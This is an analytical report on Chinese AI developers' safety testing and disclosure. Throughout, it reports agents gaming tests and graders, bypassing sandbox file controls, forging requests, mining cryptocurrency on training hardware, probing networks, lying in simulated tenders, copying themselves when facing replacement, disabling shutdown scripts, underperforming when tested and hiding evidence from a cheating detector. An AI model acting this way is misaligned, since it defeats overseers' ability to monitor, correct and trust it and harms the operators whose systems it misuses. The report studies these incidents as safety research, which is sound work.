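Xiaomi's model makes 16 attempts at each task during training. Suppose four pass the test and one of the four cheated. If the grader misses the cheat, the average reward is 0.25 and all four passes, including the cheat, get a signal of +0.75. If the grader catches it, only three attempts count as passes and the average falls to about 0.19. The honest passes then get about +0.81 and the cheat gets about −0.19, so training discourages cheating instead of encouraging it. Xiaomi then adjusts the signals for code quality.

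Xiaomi reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run of both its models. Each batch contained about 25,000 attempts, so 2% of a batch would be about 500. The true number could be higher because the figure excludes any cheating the grader missed. Xiaomi also noticed that models trained without this grader increasingly used subtler methods, loosening checks or changing settings to pass the tests without copying anything.

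### DeepSeek's forged messages and crashed machines

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform on which DeepSeek trained and evaluated its models from V3.2 to V4.1. One unit of the platform runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. At that scale, an event that occurs in one sandbox in 100,000 would happen about 30 times a day.

DeepSeek's agents also looked for published solutions online. Some searched the platform's logs for leftover answers and tried to send the platform forged requests that appeared to come from the user. DeepSeek responded by restricting access to files and internal communication channels. An agent then tried to bypass the new file controls and damaged the file system, which shut down. Huang and colleagues do not report that the agent obtained the protected files.

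Other failures were accidents. One agent searched every file on a machine and triggered a fault that crashed the operating system. Another was supposed to attack a separate target machine but ran the attack inside its own sandbox and crashed that system instead. Many of DeepSeek's sandboxes share their host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a crash can also interrupt other tasks. These accidents are less sinister than forged messages, but they are also a risk for a company that gives an agent broad access to its servers.

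DeepSeek also gave each task its own list of permitted network destinations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these controls solve only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour. They measured the platform's speed and memory use, but not whether the controls reduced cheating. They did not date the incidents or name the models involved, so a user of V4.1 cannot tell which incidents involved that model.

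### What Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax left out

Moonshot disclosed much less. According to Colville, it reported that K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing because increasingly capable agents "explore more aggressively". In the launch post, Moonshot had warned that K3 could be too proactive but had not mentioned crashes. Its explanation for the crashes does not make clear whether the agents were cheating or merely clumsy, and DeepSeek found that either can crash a machine. According to Open Source For You, AgentENV, the sandbox software behind K3's agent training, gives each sandbox its own kernel and network. This should confine many crashes to one sandbox, though Moonshot may have wanted that design for other reasons.

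Z.ai, like Xiaomi and DeepSeek, has reported that agents used their sandboxes' network access to look for answers, Colville writes. An independent test suggests that this behavior is not limited to Chinese models. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) covers 89 command-line tasks in which the model could open a folder containing the tests and a hidden solution. At the first of four prompt levels, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cheated on 25.0% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 15.9%. At the fourth, which told the models not to read the folder, the rates were 4.5% and zero. The difference at the fourth level, four cases in 88 against none, could easily be chance, although in one of the four GLM-5.2's reasoning relied on a loophole in the wording of the ban.

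Colville considers MiniMax the most opaque of these developers. Its blog posts on the M2 and M3 models discuss reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in the training of realistic chatbots, but not whether agents tried to escape their sandboxes. *Evo-Bench* (2026), an outside study, makes that omission more awkward. It tested models on improving the software around another agent and gave them wide access, including to the expected answers for some tasks. An audit for cheating then found that only M3 had tried to hide evidence from the detector.

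A single audit finding, reported without a frequency, is weak evidence of how M3 usually behaves. But concealment is more serious than ordinary cheating because it can make misbehaviour harder to detect by looking at what agents have done, which is how Xiaomi and DeepSeek found the misbehaviour they reported.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), which introduced ROME, an open-source agent built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, reports that the agent caused security violations during training. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of violations coming from the team's training servers. The team suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning, with no clear pattern, over several training runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training logs and found that the agent had started the activity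 itself.

The agent opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba Cloud and used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. The firewall also recorded attempts to probe the internal network. Nobody had asked for any of this, and the agent's tasks did not require it.

Reward hacking explains why an agent looks for a leaked answer, which earns a reward, but it does not obviously explain mining, which earns no reward on a coding task. The logs are good evidence that the agent took these actions. *Let It Flow* describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning in agents that can use tools, but it reports no experiment to test this, so the explanation remains a guess. The paper also does not report how often the agent mined or where the proceeds would have gone.

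In response, the team planted hazards in otherwise ordinary tasks, such as a coding job in which altering a protected system file would be a shortcut. It produced examples of an agent completing these tasks safely and used those examples in later training. The account of the incident includes no before-and-after measurement, so it is unclear how well this worked.

It is also unclear whether ROME escaped. The team wrote that the behaviour arose "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox". Its sandbox software was supposed to restrict each agent's network access, but the team did not explain whether that restriction was missing, faulty or in force when the agent connected to the outside computer. Colville finds that no Chinese technical paper discloses an agent breaking through a properly secured sandbox. ROME does not clearly contradict him, but his claim is hard to disprove because people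 can call almost any sandbox badly secured once an agent has got out. By his own account, the agents in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident first got beyond their sandbox through an internal service that was allowed to use the internet.

### Alibaba's comparison of escape attempts

In late September 2026, Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, published a paper comparing how likely models are to try to leave a sandbox. According to Colville, the researchers tested Alibaba's latest model, Qwen3.8, alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to obtain answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried.

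The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, so their ranking reflects only how inclined each model was to try. A model that often tries and fails could rank above one that rarely tries but escapes. Inclination still matters because sandboxes sometimes have faults, and a model that never looks for a way out will not find them. Alibaba had an interest in a result that put a competitor's model at the top, though it did report its own model's attempts.

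The Qwen team had argued in June that prolonged training towards an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking. If that is right, developers should expect every new generation of agents to look for shortcuts, and an account like DeepSeek's will need regular updates.

### Reuters' review and the simulated tender

Reuters looked for similar behaviour beyond the developers' own papers, examining more than 200 documents and interviewing a dozen experts and people familiar with the Chinese industry, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. Reuters found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested boundaries, but no evidence that such an agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. A few weeks later, a DeepSeek model disabled shutdown software in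 Fangcun's tests, which were also simulated.

Most of the 20 or more cases come from controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures, so the total is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. In a December 2025 study, researchers gave 11 agents broken tools and missing files. Agents with Chinese and American models guessed answers, simulated results or fabricated files instead of admitting failure. The researchers told Reuters that this differed from hallucination because the agents had information showing that the task had failed. In a March 2025 study, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a system using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B copied itself to another computing environment after learning that it would be replaced.

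One study shows how much the set-up matters. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, simulated business tenders in 50 scenarios, with two agents competing for each contract. Each agent knew its own side's true abilities, costs and timetable, but the client saw only what the bidders claimed. GPT-4o played the client and, in a separate role with access to the private facts, counted false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened, rewrote its own instructions and tried again, with no change to its weights.

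The table gives percentages before and after this learning step, when the instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with deceptive content | Bids won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88 → 94 | 52 → 68 | 8 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84 → 92 | 40 → 60 | 4 → 20 |
| Kimi K2 | 88 → 92 | 44 → 56 | 2 → 32 |
| GPT-5 | 94 → 98 | 64 → 78 | 6 → 48 |
| Grok 4 | 86 → 90 | 36 → 48 | 10 → 40 |
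| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 → 96 | 54 → 70 | 4 → 36 |

The American models behaved much like the Chinese ones, and GPT-5 made false claims in the largest share of sessions. With only 50 scenarios, the small differences between models are not very reliable.

Reuters reported that deception by the Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, which matches the increase in the share of deceptive turns. But Reuters gave the share of sessions with a false claim as the starting point, and that share rose by only four to eight points. *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) describes the same increase as a rise in the number of lies, but that number hardly changed. Qwen's average, for example, went from 3.62 false claims per session to 3.74.

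The tender gave the agents strong reasons to lie. They won at most 10% of their first bids, whereas two evenly matched bidders should each win about half the time, which suggests that the agents usually had the weaker offer. Their only goal was to win, the client could not check their claims, and they had no reputation to lose. The study is good evidence that models from both countries will lie under those conditions, but a poor guide to how often an agent would lie in a real tender with references and penalties.

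Ying and colleagues also tried steering the agents towards honesty as they learned. The share of deceptive turns fell to about 40% for Gemini and Kimi, and Gemini won every bid. But both models' deception counts rose from about 3.7 per session without the steering to more than five with it. The researchers interpret the rise as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, so it is hard to tell whether the steering made the agents more honest.

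Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that the Chinese examples were not particularly dangerous at agents' current abilities, but that misbehaviour becomes more competent as agents improve. Agents are improving quickly. Xiaomi reported that scores on ExploitBench, which tests the writing of browser exploits, rose from 16.6% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro to 47.9% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

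### Papers as a substitute for incident reports

Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, argues that technical papers are valuable but are not a reliable incident-reporting system. Developers decide what goes into them, subject to the wishes of the Chinese leadership. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public, and many of the labs have no whistleblower policy. He also points to a decline in public information about emergencies in China under Xi Jinping.

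The papers also support his argument because they came out too late for anyone to use them to respond to an incident while it was happening. DeepSeek's account appeared after it had finished training several generations of models. A public paper had described ROME's mining by December 2025, but the wider press didn't pick it up until March 2026.

The Hugging Face incident complicates the contrast with the United States, because OpenAI was not the first to disclose its own agents' attack either. The public learned of it from Hugging Face, the victim. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face went public, so it could not have disclosed the attack first. The ROME team was in a similar position until it matched the firewall's alerts to its logs. A duty to report would not help with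 incidents that a developer has failed to notice.

That weakens the argument that openness from American developers would be enough, but it strengthens Colville's case for more than one route to disclosure. He thinks both routes are less reliable in China, where victims and developers alike may report to the authorities without the public finding out. This applies mainly to Chinese victims, because a foreign company attacked by a Chinese agent could publish its findings, as Hugging Face did, if it could trace the attack.

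The absence of a known Chinese escape is therefore hard to interpret. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested in September that Chinese developers might need further technical advances before they encountered such cases. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that incidents might go unreported. Both could be true, and documents and interviews are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. An incident that stayed inside a developer's systems, as ROME's mostly did, would have no outside victim to report it, so the public would probably learn of it only if the developer disclosed it.

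## Safety tests required or run inside China

Companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public must test them for forbidden content, and a national standard requires at least 90% of answers to be acceptable. Chinese developers therefore do more safety testing than their release documents show. The required tests deal mainly with political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, and do not measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The requirement covers public services but not weights that a developer only offers for download, and companies do not have to publish their scores.

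### The Basic Safety Requirements

China's main regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, requires a security assessment. In March 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the "Basic Safety Requirements" to set a clear standard for that assessment, according to SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European bodies. A more detailed national version, translated into English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it.

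The standard is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports the government's registration of such services. It lists 31 types of risk in five groups.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum test questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
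| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical and mental health, reputation, privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 20 |

An assessment draws on three banks of questions, which the standard says should be updated at least once a month.

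| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

With minimum-size samples, a service could pass the content test with 100 unacceptable answers. It would also have to refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones.

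The permitted questions have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. To pass, a model therefore has to answer many political questions in a way the assessor finds acceptable, rather than refuse to discuss politics. This may be one reason R1-0528 gave so many short replies that read like official statements.

Every question counts equally toward the pass marks, however serious the subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions contained the minimum 50 on terrorism and extremism, a model that answered all 50 unacceptably and the rest perfectly would score 97.5%. The refusal test is stricter, but 20 questions on one type of risk are only 4% of a 500-question bank, so the same model could also fail all 20 and still pass. The percentages alone would not reveal this pattern, though an assessor would presumably notice it.

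The content test seems to apply to the model before any filter, because the standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, without further processing. If assessors follow that definition, the test is harder to pass than a test of a finished app. On questions like those in DeepSeek's in-house test, R1 would have failed without its filter (25.2% of answers unsafe) and passed with it (8.5%). Its 67.6% refusal rate in China Unicom's study was also well short of 95%. Official questions may be easier than those in either test, so neither result shows that R1 would fail a real assessment.

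The standard separately requires providers to screen what users type, using keywords, classification models or other means. The assessment appendix calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, which may help explain why the filter around DeepSeek's own service starts with a keyword search.

The standard sets no maximum success rate for jailbreaks and injection attacks, so a service could formally pass even if a common jailbreak worked on it nearly every time. Providers have to monitor inputs for malicious attacks, and assessors check that they have a detection method and keep logs. Assessors likewise rely on records showing that the provider has looked for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

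It is also unclear how strictly the authorities enforce these requirements. The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the two refusal rates appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard is a recommendation, but a company that needs to register a service has a strong reason to meet it. CSET doubts that the stricter provisions are enforceable, given intense competition and the rapid release of new models in China.

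### Who sees the results

Most of the assessment involves inspecting a company's internal records and testing its model. The standard is written for providers, regulators and outside assessors, and its transparency rules don't require providers to publish the scores. Providers must tell users what the service is suitable for and what its limitations are, and summarize the models and algorithms it uses. DeepSeek or Alibaba could therefore have a full set of results for a model and show them to the authorities without including any in its technical report.

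The Chinese government's algorithm registry lists public-facing generative AI services, but its entries don't show how often a model gave harmful answers. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* cites an analysis of 3,739 generative AI tools in the registry in 2025. The registry is a far more complete list of public-facing AI products than the United States has.

Rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. These reports could help regulators respond quickly, but they do not fill the gap in testing. A model that fails a jailbreak test has not caused an incident, and the rules may not cover an agent that misbehaves inside a developer's own systems.

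Regulators may not be receiving much information about advanced risks either. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft the national standard, Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would. It relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report to the government in time.

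In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, said that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). The national standard already covers the first two, so his remark suggests that those checks are not yet done regularly.

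### Weights without a service

As worded, the standard does not apply these duties to a developer that only publishes model weights. It defines a generative AI service as one that provides generated content to the public, and a provider as someone who offers that service through an interface such as an app or API. It has no separate clause for publishing weights.

The rules for models that run on a user's own device also show that the drafters had a managed product in mind. The provider must activate the service through an official channel, push security updates and include a module that reviews the model's output. A phone maker could do all this, but a developer that only publishes weights could not.

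The main developers of open-weight models usually also run a public service. DeepSeek, for example, releases its weights and offers the same models in its app, so it would have to assess the app. If the assessor tested the model's direct output, the results would also be evidence about the weights, but only in their original version, and people who download the model abroad would not see the results. A Chinese company would become a provider with its own duties if it built a public chatbot on the weights, but not if it used them only internally.

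Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has the means, legal or otherwise, to stop weight releases, so officials evidently did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That is probably right, but it does not show that anyone in government tested those models for dangerous capabilities before they came out. Officials may have accepted the risk without measuring it.

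Webster also doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because China already monitors its internet closely, the strongest models need expensive hardware, and developers build some political restrictions into the weights. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. In Shen (2026), Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, made a similar prediction and added biosecurity as a possible reason. The Commerce Ministry's later proposal for an export ban fits both forecasts. It is also much closer to a rule about capability than anything in the Basic Safety Requirements.

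### Tests by CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory

CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, runs the most regular public programme of AI safety tests in China, working with the AI Industry Alliance, which helps bring in developers. CAICT's benchmark launched in April 2024 with topics that included whether a model showed an appetite for power or hostility to humanity, which are closer to alignment testing than to content control.

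In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested how well seven language models and nine multimodal models resisted attacks such as prompt injection. ChinAI reports that CAICT did not publicly disclose which companies the scores belonged to. CAICT's update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, meaning false or invented answers.

CAICT tested security again in July 2025, when it assessed how safe 15 models were at coding. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four Z.ai's GLM models and two DeepSeek models. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

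CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, but only four models received one of the two best ratings, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. The totals do not show whether either of DeepSeek's models was among the two high-risk ones. A customer also cannot tell from a rating alone whether a model writes insecure code by mistake or helps people who ask for malicious code. An ordinary software company would worry more about insecure code, while help with malicious code matters more for public safety.

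CAICT named R1 as the model in a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group. They found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. The finding is consistent with other evidence that R1's reasoning can contain material missing from its final answer. But "sensitive" is a broad term in Chinese regulation, so the 6% may include politically awkward reasoning as well as dangerous instructions.

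CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often, or three times as often, when testers tried to induce it. CAICT did not name the model, and without the starting rate, the increase could be from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme covers coding models, platforms for developing AI, smartphones and agents. One test measures how much coding an AI system does autonomously, which could be relevant to dangerous capabilities. Publishing named results would be an improvement on 2025. However, participation is voluntary, and companies that expect to do badly have little reason to apply.

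Other Chinese benchmarks have been updated less regularly. When ChinAI checked in 2025, SuperCLUE-Safety had not added new models since January 2024, and Flames, a test of values from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, had not been updated since December 2023.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has since come much closer to dangerous-capability testing. In 2025 it assessed about 20 models for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and reported that none had crossed its red lines. Chinese institutions can therefore run such tests, but the registration standard does not require them, and a one-off study cannot cover later models.

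### Voluntary commitments and Framework 3.0

In December 2024, Chinese AI companies also signed voluntary safety commitments that go beyond the standard. The AI Industry Alliance organised the commitments, which include promises to test models but do not themselves disclose safety results.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, the broadest official account of AI risk, is also voluntary. TC260 prepared version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Earlier versions had treated loss of control mostly as a future possibility. The 2024 version said that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

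Version 3.0 describes such behaviour as something that has already started. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that:

- disabled or rewrote shutdown scripts after being told to stop
- performed worse on purpose, or hid what they had done, when they recognised a test
- exploited flaws in a test environment to break out and enter real outside systems.

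These reports closely resemble cases described in other countries, and Fangcun found the shutdown behaviour in a DeepSeek model the following month. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations harder to trust. TC260 also says that self-improving AI systems could develop faster than people can predict or manage.

TC260 acknowledges the two main weaknesses of open weights: people can remove the safeguards, and developers cannot repair copies that others have downloaded. It also criticises closed models for opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit. Yet no testing duty applies to weight releases.

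Other parts of the framework cover illegal content, bias, personal data and the interruption of chip supplies by foreign export controls, which have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already noted growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in version 2.0. Chinese policy has added these newer concerns while keeping content control.

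The framework grades risk by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that there are five grades. The framework does not require a developer to run a particular test once its model reaches a certain level of ability. Its criteria are broader than those for Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels, which depend on what a model can do. Use and scale make sense as criteria for a hospital chatbot, but they are hard to apply to open weights because the developer doesn't know who will use them or for what.

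Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. China's Foreign Ministry also describes the framework's measures as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Because companies depend on official approval, a developer may find it unwise to ignore a recommendation, but outsiders cannot check whether a company has followed it.

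China may introduce binding rules for AI agents. In May 2026, the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, who heads the safety research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the final standard sets pass marks for obeying a shutdown command or staying inside a sandbox, it will go well beyond the 31 content risks that services must now test for.

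## Counts and rankings of published safety tests

Companies and officials don't publish the scores from China's required tests, so outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish. In October 2026, Baptista reported for Reuters (*Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*) that the research firm SemiAnalysis had looked for safety results for 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found them for 31 (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1%) had a result at or before launch.

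SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the 3.6% has no baseline. The nearest substitute is an index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The index gives an F for risk assessment to all three Chinese companies it covers, but also to France's Mistral.

### What SemiAnalysis counted

The nine companies are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis collected 741 product models and 116 research models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It recorded each model's release date, licence and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. A result could be either a number or a substantive conclusion.

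SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models and a published result for 31. Press accounts of the count do not explain the other 13, which probably came with a general statement about safety that did not meet the definition of a disclosure. Counting all 13 would raise the share of models with a disclosure only to 5.1%.

Of the 31 results, 22 were published after the model's release. R1 would be one of the 22, because its safety report came out months after its weights.

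The 3.6% is also an average over about five years and over both open-weight and closed models. There could be a recent improvement, or a large difference between the two kinds of model, that the average doesn't show.

### How much the variants matter

SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately and did not extend a main model's result to the others. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, the experimental R1-Zero and six distilled models together, and it later published safety results for R1 alone. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, this counts as eight releases with one result, or 12.5%, although most people would call it one product with a safety report.

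The strict rule is right here, because R1 went through a training stage for harmlessness and the other seven did not. It is less fair to a company that re-releases a model in a compressed format, because the original results would probably still be a reasonable guide. Companies also differ in how they name and divide their releases, and SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies on safety by their percentages.

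A rough calculation suggests that variants do not account for most of the gap. If the 857 releases belong to families with five members on average, there are about 171 families. Even on the most generous assumption, that each of the 31 results belongs to a different family, only 18% of families would have a result. For half of them to have one, the average family would need about 14 members. Leaving out the research models would narrow the gap less, since the share would rise only to 4.2% even if all 31 results were for product models.

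A count of flagships is more relevant to most users, since few people choose a minor variant of an old model. Seven prominent releases from the companies in the count are R1, V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and K3 from Moonshot, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. R1 is the only one whose developer is known to have published results for refusals and jailbreaks. DeepSeek and Z.ai launched V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 with cybersecurity scores, which might count as results for a dangerous capability. The share is therefore one in seven, or three in seven if the cybersecurity scores are included.

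Seven releases are too few for a reliable percentage, and outside testers had drawn attention to most of them. Still, the flagships probably do better than the full list, which would fit with companies saving their testing reports for important models. No developer is known to have published a refusal or jailbreak result at the launch of any of the seven.

### Cyber scores without biology

According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis also said that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattack, biology and loss of control. This claim does not depend on how anyone counts variants.

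A developer would have to cover all three areas to disprove this claim. The claim is therefore consistent with partial disclosures, such as Z.ai's and DeepSeek's cyber scores, and with tests by others, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 study, which was not a developer's account of its own release.

The partial disclosures so far all concern hacking. That may be because a high score there also helps sell the model to security teams, whereas a company gains no customers by showing that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A finding that it could not would be reassuring but would still raise questions about how thoroughly the company had tested it.

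American companies' published safety results can also be incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes a reviewer who found "gaping holes" in the risk assessment by xAI, which makes Grok, including a lack of data on whether its model could automate AI research.

### The AI Safety Index

The institute publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent it to seven outside experts. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

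The experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators:

- Risk assessment covers dangerous-capability tests, outside testing before release, independent review and rewards for people who report flaws.
- Current harms covers scores on safety benchmarks, protection against fine-tuning, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks covers how a company identifies risks and what it has promised to do about them.
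- Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers published instructions and behaviour rules for models, incident reports, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

Each expert could decide how much weight to give an indicator, and not everyone graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades into an overall score between 0 (F) and 4.3 (A+). The table compares the latest overall results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025) and adds the risk assessment grades.

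| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | D | F |
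| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | D | F |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | – | F |

The Chinese companies did badly in July on risk assessment, the area closest to SemiAnalysis's subject. The institute wrote that they, like Mistral, offered little or nothing to assess. The fall in their scores may reflect a change in the panel or stricter expectations, since one harsher reviewer can shift an average of at most seven opinions. New criteria do not explain it, because the area had six indicators in both editions. The safest reading is that the Chinese companies were far behind the three leaders both times.

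Some other parts of the index have little to do with testing. Under information sharing, one indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Z.ai did, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Neither indicator affects the risk assessment grades.

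A company can also get an F for risk assessment without its models behaving badly. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C− for current harms, a full letter grade above Meta's D−. Reviewers thought Alibaba's benchmark results were better than expected and said it was more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

The July grades have an evidence cutoff of 3 June, so they do not cover GLM-5.2. CAISI found no agent-security results from Z.ai for that model. The index has not graded Moonshot.

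### Credit for Chinese regulation

Critics often object that rankings like this favour American practices. US companies write voluntary safety frameworks, while Chinese companies follow government rules and may see no need to write their own. The institute tried to allow for this difference. In December it said that China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, together with its voluntary technical standards, gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators" than Western companies, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

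For the July ratings, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each area, along with the European code of practice and several US state laws. The reviewers gave the Chinese companies some credit. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect regulation rather than the companies' own leadership, so their grades would presumably have been lower without that regulation. It also criticised the companies for leaving the most serious risks to the government, which it called "complete passivity".

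That criticism is fair for risks that the government does not yet require anyone to test for, such as biological weapons. A company that does exactly what the registration standard requires will have no result to report on them. The criticism is less fair as a general complaint, because following a binding rule is at least as valuable as keeping a voluntary promise, and the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development.

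However, the credit may be too generous for open-weight models, because a company in another country learns nothing from the required tests or the incident reports about the weights it is about to download.

Z.ai told the institute in 2025 that it was working on a plan for existential risk. In July 2026, it still had not published a safety framework and again received an F for existential safety, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral.

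### Open weights outside China

Chinese AI companies may have published few safety tests because they are Chinese or because they release their models' weights. Comparing DeepSeek with Anthropic cannot separate these explanations, because the two companies differ in both respects.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best evidence against blaming open weights for sparse safety disclosures. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, it also published tests of a version it had fine-tuned to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. That version still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields.

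This kind of test suits an open-weight model better than a refusal score does, but it has limits. OpenAI tested its own product, and someone with better data or a better method might later get more capability from the same weights. Still, OpenAI did this extra work because it was going to lose control of the model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have published nothing similar for the flagship models described above.

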